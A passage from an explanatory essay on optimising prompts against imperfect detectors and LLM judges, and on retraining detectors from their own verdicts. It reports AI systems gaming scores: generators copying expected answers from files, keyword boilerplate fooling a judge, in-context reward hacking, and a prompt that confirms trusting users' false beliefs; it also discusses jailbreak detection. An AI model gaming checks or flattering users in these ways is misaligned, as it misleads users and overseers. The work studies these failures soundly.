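| Faults among accepted outputs | 2.6% | 15% |

B ranks first although it delivers fewer sound answers and six times as many faulty ones. In the lease example, B could be the short prompt, whose answers overlook amendments but always cite a real clause. A detector's miss rate varies by prompt, because some faults are easier to catch than others and prompts differ in which faults they produce.

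An optimiser searching for the highest pass rate is likely to find prompts like B when making faults harder to detect is easier than correcting them. If A's faults changed form so that the detector missed half of them instead of a tenth, A's pass rate would rise by 8 points even though no answer had improved. Achieving the same gain by correcting answers would require eliminating nearly half of A's faults.

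With 50 test cases per prompt, B ranks first about three times in four. With 1,000, B almost always ranks first, so a bigger test only makes the operator more confident in the wrong prompt. Testing on unseen cases doesn't help either if the same detector scores them. Retries make the difference between the prompts even harder to see. Within three attempts, about 99% of requests get an accepted answer from A and more than 99% from B, but 2.6% of A's accepted answers are still faulty, compared with 15% of B's.

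An expert who reviewed 100 accepted answers from each prompt would expect to find about 3 faults from A and 15 from B. Reviewing all 200 answers at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, which is reasonable for a change that will affect thousands of answers.

### Failures in a working system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt optimisers in production for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code assessment. The detector for much of this work was a language model, which Wahi calls the judge. The study covers ten sets of test cases, and several of the failures it reports come from early versions of the system.

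The early failures led Wahi to divide the work among four components, all of them language-model agents:

- The Orchestrator runs the tests, stores the results and applies changes. Only this component can use tools.
- The Critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not write prompt text.
- The Optimizer uses the diagnosis to draft a small edit to the prompt.
- The Teacher reads the edit and approves or rejects it.

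Each edit must pass mechanical checks before it reaches the Teacher, and the Teacher can't overrule them. The Orchestrator then applies the edit, reruns the tests and keeps the edit only if the pass rate has not fallen.

In one early failure, the optimiser was rewriting the judge's prompt. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the system kept whichever instructions brought those ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software recorded each missing rating as a 3. Because the judge's actual ratings had included too many 4s and 5s, a constant 3 was closer to the reference. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the system selected the broken prompt. Wahi reports that only a human audit caught the problem.

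In another failure, human reviewers had marked contract clauses as compliant or not, but a bug in the software that loaded their decisions reversed some of them. An agreement without mandatory tax clauses was labelled "compliant". The generator correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked its answer as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score. Labels from outside the detector can also mislead the optimiser if they are wrong, because it fits the prompt to their errors too.

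The closest match to prompt B was a case of keyword mimicry. The judge compared the generator's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser responded by instructing the generator to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the generator was no more precise at identifying defects. Both percentages are rough because the compliance test sets had at most 19 cases. They must also come from different numbers of cases, since in sets that small 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%.

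In early runs, some generators had access to files and copied the expected answers from saved results instead of doing the task. Scores on six test sets reached 100%, compared with 35% to 89% after Wahi removed their file access. A badly written test case exposed the copying because its expected answer named a full stop as a serious violation, which no real analysis would produce. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

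### Can the operator simply improve the judge?

Wahi rewrote the judge's instructions in six rounds, trying to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. The test set contained 54 code directories.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
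| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, not after | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that telling a judge what to value has little effect and that limiting what it can do works better. In the last round, the judge had to write its reasons before giving a score, so it could no longer pick a score first and justify it afterwards.

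That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. On 54 directories, the first five rounds differ by at most two directories, and the last round beats the first by three. Wahi ran each round once and found that repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case. People rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their ratings rated the other 39.

The judge's tuning also showed a form of the winner's curse. One prompt matched the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 directories Wahi used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 15 are among the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Some of the drop may be because the two sets' labels came from different sources.

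### How well did the safeguards work?

Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals by the automatic checks:

- Six edits lowered the pass rate when the system reran the tests, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher had approved all six.
- Three edits told the generator to read files or run commands.
- Two edits added too many examples.
- One edit replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder.
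- One run passed an impossible test case.

Wahi overstates the result by describing each of these as a bad change that the checks prevented. In the placeholder case, by Wahi's own account, an automatic gate promoted the change and a human caught it. In the two cases with too many examples, the Optimizer may only have followed its instructions, which allowed three examples while the check allowed one. The six reversals are more convincing because they show that reading an edit is a poor way to predict its effect. But rerunning the tests can only catch edits that lower the score, so it would have kept the keyword mimicry, which raised the score.

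Wahi also acknowledges a weakness in the system's retry loop. When the Teacher rejects an edit, the Optimizer can revise it up to three times, with access to the earlier objections. An edit that succeeds on the third attempt may be better, or the Optimizer may have learned what this particular Teacher accepts. Generators that receive the detector's objections may carry the same risk, as inferred in the previous section. Wahi limits the number of attempts partly for this reason, but says this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

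All these results come from single runs with models from one family, mostly on fewer than 20 cases. Nobody else can repeat them because Wahi has not released the system. Wahi came across the failures while pursuing other goals, so the study is good evidence that they happen in practice, but not of how often they happen.

### When one model both writes and judges

In an earlier experiment, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) measured how far a judge's scores can move away from human opinion. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, they had a model repeatedly revise a single text in response to a judge's comments and scores. They called the result *in-context reward hacking*: the judge's scores rise while the quality stays flat or falls, even though nobody has retrained the model.

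Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays written by people. The same model played both author and judge, under different instructions. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it, for five rounds. The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same criteria. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

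With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge scored the rewritten versions much higher than the human raters did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Their scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. A second copy of the judge, given each essay without the earlier conversation, produced scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the repeated exchange, not simply from using a model as a judge.

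The gap was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both were given three rounds instead of one. When one was given more of the history than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and the scores humans gave its output rose again in the later rounds. The practical lesson for an operator is to use a detector that hasn't been given the earlier attempts for the final check.

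Later studies with newer models mostly trained the generator instead of changing its prompt. They found that judges can be exploited, but their results differ on how much a stronger judge helps. In *RLSR* (2025), generators quickly learned to fool small judges but not GPT-4o. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that wrong answers evolved to convince one judge also convinced larger judges and judges from other model families. The same problem appeared without any training when the system picked the highest-scoring of several answers, which is close to what a prompt optimiser does. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut its miss rate from 72% to 1%. This method suits mathematics problems with a single correct answer, but would be harder to apply to an essay or a contract summary.

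### When does ranking produce real improvement?

The best results, measured on cases the optimiser has not used, come from scores based on known answers. Agrawal and colleagues report an overall gain of 13% for GEPA on such tests, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2. Hu and Tang's measurements partly support this. GEPA gained 19 points on question types but little where the starting prompt was already good or the generator already solved most of the cases, so the first few rounds on a poor prompt are likely to help most.

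Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found an average gain of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on unseen ones, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. They also found that some individual answers changed from right to wrong. A higher average can therefore hide a loss on a type of request that matters a great deal to some users.

Wahi's largest test set, of 100 contract cases, is a more realistic example. The optimiser worked on 81 cases and had no access to the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points (nine cases) in the first group and 10.5 points (two cases) in the second, which Wahi considers the only result in the study that supports a claim about new cases. A language model judged both groups by comparing the outputs with written requirements. The result is some evidence that the improvement wasn't luck, but it doesn't rule out that the new prompt was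 better at getting outputs past the judge.

Gains may also disappear when the task changes. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that prompts optimised for one benchmark often lose their advantage on another, and that this holds for several generators. An operator whose users start asking a different kind of question should therefore compare the prompts again.

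One advantage of selecting prompts over retraining a model is that people can read the result. Wahi notes in a follow-up, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), that a flawed standing prompt can spoil a whole class of answers, but an operator can inspect it and return to an earlier version.

Biddulph and Carroll tested how much reading the prompts helps in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They ran GEPA with deliberately exploitable scores, one of which rewarded the generator for agreeing with the false beliefs of users who tended to trust AI advice. The winning prompt explicitly told the generator to sort users into sceptics and believers, correct the sceptics and confirm whatever the believers suspected. When another model removed such passages from the prompts, the exploitation decreased and the useful instructions remained.

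Reading the prompt doesn't reveal every problem. In a few cases, the remaining text still caused some of the unwanted behaviour indirectly. And if the generator already exploits the score without being told to, the optimiser doesn't need to add the trick to the prompt. A prompt that asks for short answers with one citation looks harmless, and the property company couldn't tell from reading it that the detector misses overlooked amendments.

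## What does a detector learn from the outputs it has accepted?

The effect of retraining depends mostly on where the labels come from. A detector that learns from its own verdicts tends to become more consistent, so it stops making occasional mistakes but can start making its usual mistakes every time. A detector that learns from real outcomes can correct its false passes, but not its false alarms, because nobody finds out how the blocked answers would have turned out.

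### Three practices that are easy to confuse

An operator could describe any of these practices as training the detector on its own traffic.

| Practice | In the lease example | What it adds | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use accepted outputs as examples of sound work | "Ninety days, clause 14" becomes a model answer | Current questions and wording | All flagged outputs, and the faults among accepted ones |
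| Use all outputs, with the detector's verdicts as labels | "Thirty days" becomes an example of a fault, "ninety days" of a sound answer | The same, plus faults the detector can already recognise | Which verdicts were wrong |
| Use accepted outputs, with real outcomes as labels | The label for "ninety days" depends on what happens after the company gives notice | Evidence from outside the detector | What would have happened with flagged outputs |

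The labels a detector assigns to its own training data contain no new evidence about which outputs are sound. These labels can still help, because training averages over many verdicts and can cancel out random mistakes.

Outcomes bring new evidence, but they can also mislead. A landlord has no reason to dispute a notice that is a month longer than the contract requires. If the operator treats an undisputed notice as proof of a sound answer, "ninety days" is wrongly labeled sound, even though the label came from outside the detector.

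### A thousand outputs, labelled by the detector

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 outputs are sound, 160 have a familiar fault and 40 have an unfamiliar one. The detector flags 95% of the familiar faults, 40% of the unfamiliar ones and 5% of the sound outputs. The operator then retrains it on all 1,000 outputs, using the detector's verdicts as labels. In this simplified illustration, the new detector can distinguish the three kinds and gives each the verdict that most of its examples received.

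| Kind of output | Flagged | Passed | New verdict | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 sound | 40 | 760 | Pass | 40 false alarms | 0 |
| 160 with a familiar fault | 152 | 8 | Flag | 8 false passes | 0 |
| 40 with an unfamiliar fault | 16 | 24 | Pass | 24 false passes | 40 false passes |
| Total | 208 | 792 | | 72 | 40 |

Total errors fall from 72 to 40, so the detector's accuracy rises from 92.8% to 96%. But false passes rise from 32 to 40, and the share of faults among accepted outputs rises from 4.0% to 4.8%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false alarm.

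Another round of retraining would change nothing, because the detector now gives every output of the same kind the same verdict. It no longer raises the 16 flags that were a hint of the unfamiliar fault.

In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) analyse mathematically why the random errors disappear. They consider two classes of data in which each training label has the same chance, below one half, of being randomly flipped. They train a classifier on these labels, replace the labels with the classifier's predictions and train again. In one illustration, this raises accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes are far apart, but does not improve it when they are close together.

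The 40 scattered false alarms in the example resemble that kind of noise, but the unfamiliar faults don't, because 60% of them are mislabeled, all in the same direction. The proof therefore doesn't cover these faults, and averaging makes their labeling errors worse.

### Can the operator save the minority verdicts?

Real training rarely follows a strict majority rule. If the new detector reproduced the old proportions and flagged a random 40% of the unfamiliar faults, retraining would change nothing.

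A detector could also turn the proportions into a score, giving sound outputs 0.05, unfamiliar faults 0.40 and familiar faults 0.95. With a cutoff of 0.2 instead of 0.5, it would catch every fault without raising a false alarm. The majority rule therefore discarded useful information in the old verdicts.

But the operator can't tell from the verdicts alone that 0.2 is the right cutoff. Sound answers of an unusual kind, such as those that cite an amendment instead of the main contract, might also be flagged 40% of the time. Somebody has to check a few of the answers to find out which kind is faulty.

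*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a more careful way to automatically label mathematical proofs for retraining an error detector. The system analyses each proof several times, which makes it more likely to find a real error. A second step, called meta-verification, checks whether the reported errors are real, which is easier than finding them. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and quality checks showed that they agreed well with expert judgment.

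In the example with 1,000 outputs, eight independent verdicts would have a 98% chance of flagging an unfamiliar fault at least once. They would also flag 34% of sound outputs at least once, so the second check is essential. Repeated verdicts help only if the detector's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

### What if the store contains only accepted outputs?

The result is worse if the operator keeps only the 792 accepted outputs and labels them all as sound. The training set then has no output labelled as faulty, so a classifier can fit it perfectly by passing everything, which would let all 200 faults through.

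An operator would probably notice such a useless detector and add known faults from the original training set. Suppose these include plenty of familiar faults but no unfamiliar ones. The retrained detector again catches every familiar fault and passes all 40 unfamiliar ones. When the operator kept all the verdicts, 24 unfamiliar faults were labelled "sound" and 16 "faulty". Now the training data contains only the 24 labelled "sound", so an unfamiliar fault scores no higher than a sound output, and moving the cutoff can no longer separate the two.

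A detector can also be trained without examples of faults, by learning what accepted outputs usually look like and flagging anything rare. But the faults that are rarest among accepted outputs may not be the rarest among the original ones. Familiar faults make up 16% of the original outputs but only 1% of the accepted ones, while unfamiliar faults make up 4% of the original outputs and 3% of the accepted ones, so the unfamiliar faults now look more normal. A cutoff between 1% and 3% would catch the familiar faults and miss the unfamiliar ones. It would also flag any sound outputs rare enough to fall below it.

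The closest experiments retrain the generator, not the detector, on accepted outputs, so they support these conclusions only by inference. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) built an artificial system in which a small classifier acts as the generator and chooses among ten answers. A fixed detector accepts everything in one region of the data and is nearly always right elsewhere. Whenever it flags an answer, the system supplies the correct one.

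Without retraining, 33% of the delivered answers were wrong. When the generator learned only from the corrections, the error rate fell to 25% after eight rounds. When it also learned from its own accepted answers, the error rate fell only to 30%, so recycling accepted answers cancelled more than half of the improvement. The size of this effect depends on the artificial setup. Rajput and colleagues also tried the corrective loop with real language models, but the loop made those models worse, so they could not repeat the comparison.

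Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured the harm from false passes in real training data. They retrained a small language model on 1,300 of its own programs and varied the share that passed all the tests. When every program was correct, the model solved 7.39 percentage points more of the new problems than before. When half were correct, the gain fell roughly in proportion, to 3.59 points.

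They also compared the two kinds of detector error while keeping the number of training programs fixed. Letting faulty programs make up a quarter of the set lowered performance by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem lowered it by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results favour a strict detector for training a generator, provided that enough sound outputs remain.

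The same advice could harm a detector. A generator can learn to write sound programs from a small sample of them, but a detector also has to learn which unusual outputs are sound. If a strict detector discards the unusual outputs that are sound, it loses the examples that would correct its false alarms.

### Outcomes that arrive only for accepted outputs

Suppose instead that the operator learns whether each accepted output is faulty, for example because users report errors. Of the 792 accepted outputs, 32 are faulty, and 24 of those have the unfamiliar fault. Every label in the training set is now correct. A detector that gives each kind of output its majority label catches all 200 faults and passes all 800 sound outputs.

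This perfect result depends on how the false alarms are distributed. In the example, they were scattered at random, so most outputs of the same kind were accepted and their outcomes became known. Suppose instead that the 40 false alarms are all correct answers that rely on an amendment, and that the detector flags every such answer because it finds no match in the main contract. No user receives these answers, so their outcomes never become known, and the retraining data contains no evidence that they are correct. If the retrained detector keeps flagging them, 40 errors remain, the same number as with self-labels, but they are false alarms instead of false passes.

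Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, in which a decision determines which cases get a label. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes his work for a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether an AI system would make better decisions than its loan officers. He could look up whether customers repaid loans that the officers had approved and the AI system would have refused, but he had no repayment data for loans that the officers had refused and the AI system would have approved.

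The same is true when an operator tests a new detector on old records. The records include outcomes for every output a stricter detector would newly flag, but not for those a more lenient one would newly pass. They can therefore show that the detector should be stricter, but not that it should be more lenient.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the problem as a difference between two probabilities. The operator wants P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of outcome *Y* for an output with features *X*. The data give P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the same probability among only the outputs that were accepted earlier (*D* = 1). For outputs that were never accepted, the model can only extrapolate.

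The usual statistical correction is to give underrepresented cases more weight. If the detector accepts one in ten outputs of some kind, each accepted one counts ten times. But if it accepts none, there is nothing to weight, and collecting more accepted outputs doesn't help as long as the detector keeps rejecting that kind.

Feedback can also be missing for accepted outputs. Some systems send only uncertain cases to an expensive check. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, point out that such a system gets no feedback on whether the answers it confidently accepts are right. Their method therefore also checks a small random share of the answers it confidently accepts or rejects.

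### Guessing the missing labels

Banks have faced this problem for decades and often try to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved. The simplest method, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes as naive, labels every rejected applicant as a bad risk. In the example with 1,000 outputs, this would label all 208 flagged outputs as faulty, including the 40 sound ones, so retraining on those labels would preserve any systematic false alarms.

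De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a narrower version that uses human decisions as labels only for kinds of cases that people almost always reject. They assume that experts who agree so consistently are probably right. They tested this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The records show whether a child was later placed outside the home, but only for investigated calls.

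On the real records, the added labels made little difference to overall performance. In a partly artificial version, the experts were right by design about the cases they rejected, and a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on those cases. This failure showed up only when the test set included them. An operator who tests a retrained detector only on accepted outputs could miss the same failure.

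The method also becomes circular when the detector replaces the experts. A detector can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, for example if it flags every answer that cites an amendment.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) used data from a randomised trial that represented all applicants, not only those a lender would normally accept, which made it possible to test how well inferring labels for rejected applicants works. The inferred labels improved the scoring models only modestly. Correcting how the lender evaluated its models helped more. Using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%.

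### The false alarm that nobody corrects

The bank loan problem is a simple model of how false alarms become permanent. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that decides on a series of loan applications. If the bank grants a loan, it gains 1 if the customer repays and loses 1 if not. If it refuses, it gains nothing and doesn't find out whether the customer would have repaid.

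Suppose a bank's first few self-employed borrowers happen to default. The bank's model learns to refuse all self-employed people, so the bank never collects the repayment data that could correct the model. If the model is instead too generous to some group, the bank sees the defaults and corrects it. Similarly, retraining a detector on accepted outputs corrects its false passes once the outcomes are known, but not its false alarms.

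Pacchiano and colleagues propose a method called PLOT, which gives some rejected cases the benefit of the doubt:

1. Train a model on all accepted cases, using their real outcomes.
2. Select some of the new cases that this model would reject.
3. Add them to the training data temporarily, labelled as if the customers will repay, and train a second copy of the model.
4. Accept the cases for which the second copy predicts repayment.
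5. Record the real outcomes of the accepted cases and discard the optimistic labels.

The optimistic label matters most when there is little evidence. If the bank has seen only two similar applicants, one more example labelled "repaid" may change the prediction. If it has seen a hundred, of whom ninety defaulted, one optimistic label makes almost no difference. The bank therefore experiments on unfamiliar cases but stops when the evidence is clear.

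The paper proves a limit on the method's *regret*, which is how much less the bank gains than a lender who knows every applicant's true chance of repaying. With high probability, total regret grows at most logarithmically, so mistakes become rarer over time. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The applicants come independently from a population that doesn't change.
- The chance of repayment varies smoothly with the applicants' features.
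- No applicant's chance of repayment is close to 50%.
- The bank learns each outcome immediately.
- The operator chooses the method's settings using the gap between the applicants' chances and 50%.

The experiments used simpler settings than the proof requires. PLOT performed about as well as the best competing methods on public data sets of incomes and bank marketing, and better than them on one of handwritten digits. Among cases that the ordinary model rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one.

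Pacchiano and colleagues caution that their results may not hold when the data shift, and a loop that keeps changing its prompts shifts the data. A more basic problem is that the method needs real outcomes and would backfire with self-labels. The detector would accept a doubtful output as an experiment, and the store would record it as sound because the detector had accepted it, making the temporary optimistic label permanent.

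Experiments of this kind also deliver faulty outputs to users. In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) address this by limiting the share of accepted cases that turn out badly. Their method uses the trained model where there is enough outcome data and accepts a limited number of cases from the unexplored region. They prove that the method stays within the limit, eventually explores every group and approaches the best classifier that the limit allows. The proof assumes that the original classifier already meets the limit and that each new batch comes from the same population.

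Such a limit can slow learning. In the example with 1,000 outputs, 4.0% of the accepted outputs are faulty. If the operator allows 5%, the system can release only about 10 of the 208 flagged outputs at random, and about two of those would be sound. Unlike a bank, the operator of a text system can have an expert review some flagged answers without delivering them to anyone.

### When the cases respond to the detector

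So far, the detector has affected only which labels the operator receives. In the full loop it also changes the outputs, because the operator selects prompts by how often their answers pass. Research on *performative prediction* covers models that change the data they will later be used on. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model, repeated retraining can lead to a *stable* model, though not necessarily a good one. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

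That result assumes that the operator sees every label. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) instead models an operator who sees the features of every case but learns the outcome only if the case's score reaches a threshold. It shows that retraining on accepted cases alone can then lead as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows.

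In their counterexample, every case is good, but 90% have the feature *x* = −1 and 10% have *x* = 1. The model multiplies *x* by a number *θ*, which can be anything from 0 to some maximum, and accepts a case if the result is at least zero. The best choice is *θ* = 0, which accepts every case. But if *θ* starts slightly above zero, the model rejects all cases with *x* = −1. The accepted cases all have *x* = 1 and all turn out well, so retraining pushes *θ* to its maximum. The operator sees a perfect success rate among accepted cases while the model rejects nine in ten good cases. The model's decisions don't affect which cases arrive in this example, so the missing labels for rejected cases are enough to cause the failure.

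Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected cases in the training data and treating their unknown labels cautiously. For each rejected case, the operator sets lower and upper limits on the probability that it is good. Retraining uses the real outcomes of accepted cases and, for rejected ones, a smooth approximation of the largest loss that these limits allow.

With no other information, the probability that a rejected case would have turned out well could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Accepted cases can narrow this range if similar cases have similar probabilities. Suppose 60% of accepted cases at a given point turn out well, and the probability changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance. A rejected case one unit away must have a probability between 45% and 75%.

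For a standard linear scoring model, the largest error that one retraining step can introduce is proportional to the average gap between the upper and lower limits, *u* − *l*, counting accepted cases as zero. If the model rejects 20% of cases and the limits are 0 and 1, this average is 0.2. If the limits are 0.1 apart, it is 0.02.

These errors can build up over repeated retraining. Let *κ* be the largest error per step, and suppose that a step with full labels would shrink the distance to the stable model to a fraction *η* of what it was. The distance then eventually stays within *κ* / (1 − *η*), which is 2*κ* when *η* = 0.5 and 10*κ* when *η* = 0.9. The proof does not show that the corrected method settles on a single model.

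Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation of 400 rounds with 100,000 applicants each. It came closer to the stable model than any other method without access to all the labels, and its losses nearly matched those of retraining with every label. Training on accepted cases alone did worse, and adding accepted cases from the previous two rounds barely helped, because those cases also lacked the labels of rejected applicants.

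The main condition is that the operator knows how quickly the probability can change between similar cases. The cases the model accepts can't show this, because two explanations may agree on all of them and differ on every case it rejects. The operator therefore needs expert knowledge or some cases accepted at random. In the simulation, the true limit was 0.15 per unit. The estimate was 0.457 from 200 random acceptances, 0.287 from 2,000 and 0.207 from 10,000. Using 0.287 left the losses almost unchanged but increased the distance to the stable model from 0.212 to 0.363.

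This condition is harder to meet for text than for loans. Applicants with similar credit scores usually have similar chances of repaying. But "the notice period is sixty days" and "the notice period is ninety days" differ by only one word, and one is right and the other wrong. Measuring similarity by wording would therefore give limits that are either false or too wide to be useful. Applying the method to a detector of faulty answers would require features that track correctness, such as whether the answer considers every document that applies.

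### What retries do to the store

If the store keeps only the accepted answer to each request, it loses the evidence from the flagged attempts that came before it. Suppose the system in the 1,000-output example retries every flagged answer until one passes, and that new attempts have the same mix of faults as first attempts.

| | All attempts | Rejected and lost | Accepted and stored |
|---|---|---|---|
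| Sound | 1,010 | 51 | 960 |
| Familiar fault | 202 | 192 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar fault | 51 | 20 | 30 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,263 | 263 | 1,000 |

Familiar faults make up 80% of the faults the generator produces but only 25% of those in the store. Anyone who judged the generator by the store would wrongly conclude that most of its faults are unfamiliar. The store also lacks the 20 unfamiliar faults that the detector caught and the 51 sound answers that it flagged by mistake.

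If all requests are equally difficult, retries leave the proportions in the store unchanged, but retrying impossible requests raises the share of faulty answers. Suppose that 50 further requests have no sound answer and that their faulty answers have the same four-to-one mix. With a single attempt, the store receives 8 faulty answers from these requests, 6 of them with the unfamiliar fault. With unlimited retries, it receives 50, about 38 of them with the unfamiliar fault. Retries therefore turn 42 requests that would otherwise have been recorded as failures into training examples labelled as sound.

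Rao and colleagues also found that outputs accepted on later attempts can be much less reliable than those accepted on early ones. If the store doesn't record the attempt number, both get the same weight in retraining.

Keeping every attempt, with its verdict, complaint and attempt number, restores the original proportions if requests are equally difficult. Otherwise, difficult requests contribute more attempts than easy ones, so an operator measuring the generator's error rate should count only first attempts. The detector still assigns the labels, so even a complete store would record "ninety days" as sound.

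## When does learning from its own labels improve a detector?

Training on its own labels can improve a detector when the cases it sees change slowly enough that it still classifies nearly all of them correctly. Retraining then adapts it to the new cases, and the few wrong labels have little effect. If the detector starts out weak, or an unfamiliar kind of fault appears suddenly, retraining may not help and sometimes makes it worse.

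### Ten months of jailbreaks

The most favourable result comes from *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which tested a detector for jailbreaks, prompts that people write to make a language model break its safety rules. The test used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The detector classifies users' prompts, not the model's answers, so the experiment covers retraining but not retries or the choice of prompts. A false pass here is a jailbreak that the detector classifies as harmless.

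The team trained a small Llama model on one month of human-labelled prompts. Every week, the current detector labelled all the new prompts, and the team added them to the training set and trained a new detector on the whole set. For comparison, the team left one detector unchanged after the first month and trained another on true labels each week. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught when the detector flags 0.1% or 1% of harmless prompts.

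| Retraining | Caught at 0.1% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None after the first month | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| Weekly, with self-labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Weekly, with true labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |

At the stricter setting, training on its own labels cut the detector's miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%, as much as labelling every prompt by hand. The result held over ten runs. Piet and colleagues attribute this success to slow drift. The miss rate of a detector that was never retrained took nine months to rise from 0.2% to 5.5%, so a week-old detector still labelled almost everything correctly.

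The data made the task easier than it might be elsewhere. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The team sampled from these templates and combined each sample with a different harmful request, so the average template appears about 40 times. A detector that has learned a template can correctly label later copies of it. The team also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The human-labelled prompts from the first month stayed in the training set throughout, so the detector never depended on self-labels alone.

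### Where the same method stopped working

Piet and colleagues also varied the procedure. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at 1% false alarms.

| Variation | No retraining | Self-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels at the start | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
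| Self-labels only for the most uncertain half of new prompts | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
| Frozen model with a retrained final layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| Smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

In four of the five variations, the detector that learned from self-labels did slightly worse than one that never changed. Those differences aren't reliable, because the team ran each variation once and the 98.0% figure has a margin of error of two points. But self-labels clearly lost most of their benefit, while true labels kept theirs in every variation where the team tested them.

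With only one week of human labels, the first detector made more mistakes, and retraining passed them on. The detector couldn't reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, retraining weekly on its own labels still raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 95.5% to 97.3%, but retraining every two months gave no gain. With a month of human labels, infrequent retraining did no visible harm. A detector retrained monthly still caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the last month, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

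A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about, so its own labels for them make poor training data. These are also the prompts it most needs to learn about, which makes them good choices for expert review.

The detector did worst on AutoDAN and GCG, two families of computer-generated attacks that don't appear in the data. It caught 10% and 14%, respectively, of the attacks that produced a harmful answer. The team didn't retrain on these attacks, but the detector's own labels could hardly have helped, since it would have labeled about nine in ten of the successful attacks harmless.

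A test based on behaviour caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the test separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests and sends them to a model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the test flags the prompt. Because the test doesn't depend on what the detector has learned, it can label attacks the detector can't recognise. But on the original data it caught only 81.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, partly because it doesn't flag attempts that fail.

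### Self-poisoning in malware detection

Malware detectors face a similar problem because malicious programs keep changing and experts can label only a few of them. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes how self-training can fail through *self-poisoning*, in which the detector grows more confident in its own wrong labels.

In DroidEvolver++, for example, five simple classifiers vote on each Android app and learn from the result. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) found in *MORPH* that these updates lowered its F1 score by 2.65% compared with leaving the classifiers unchanged. F1 is high only if a detector catches most of the malware and most of its flags are correct.

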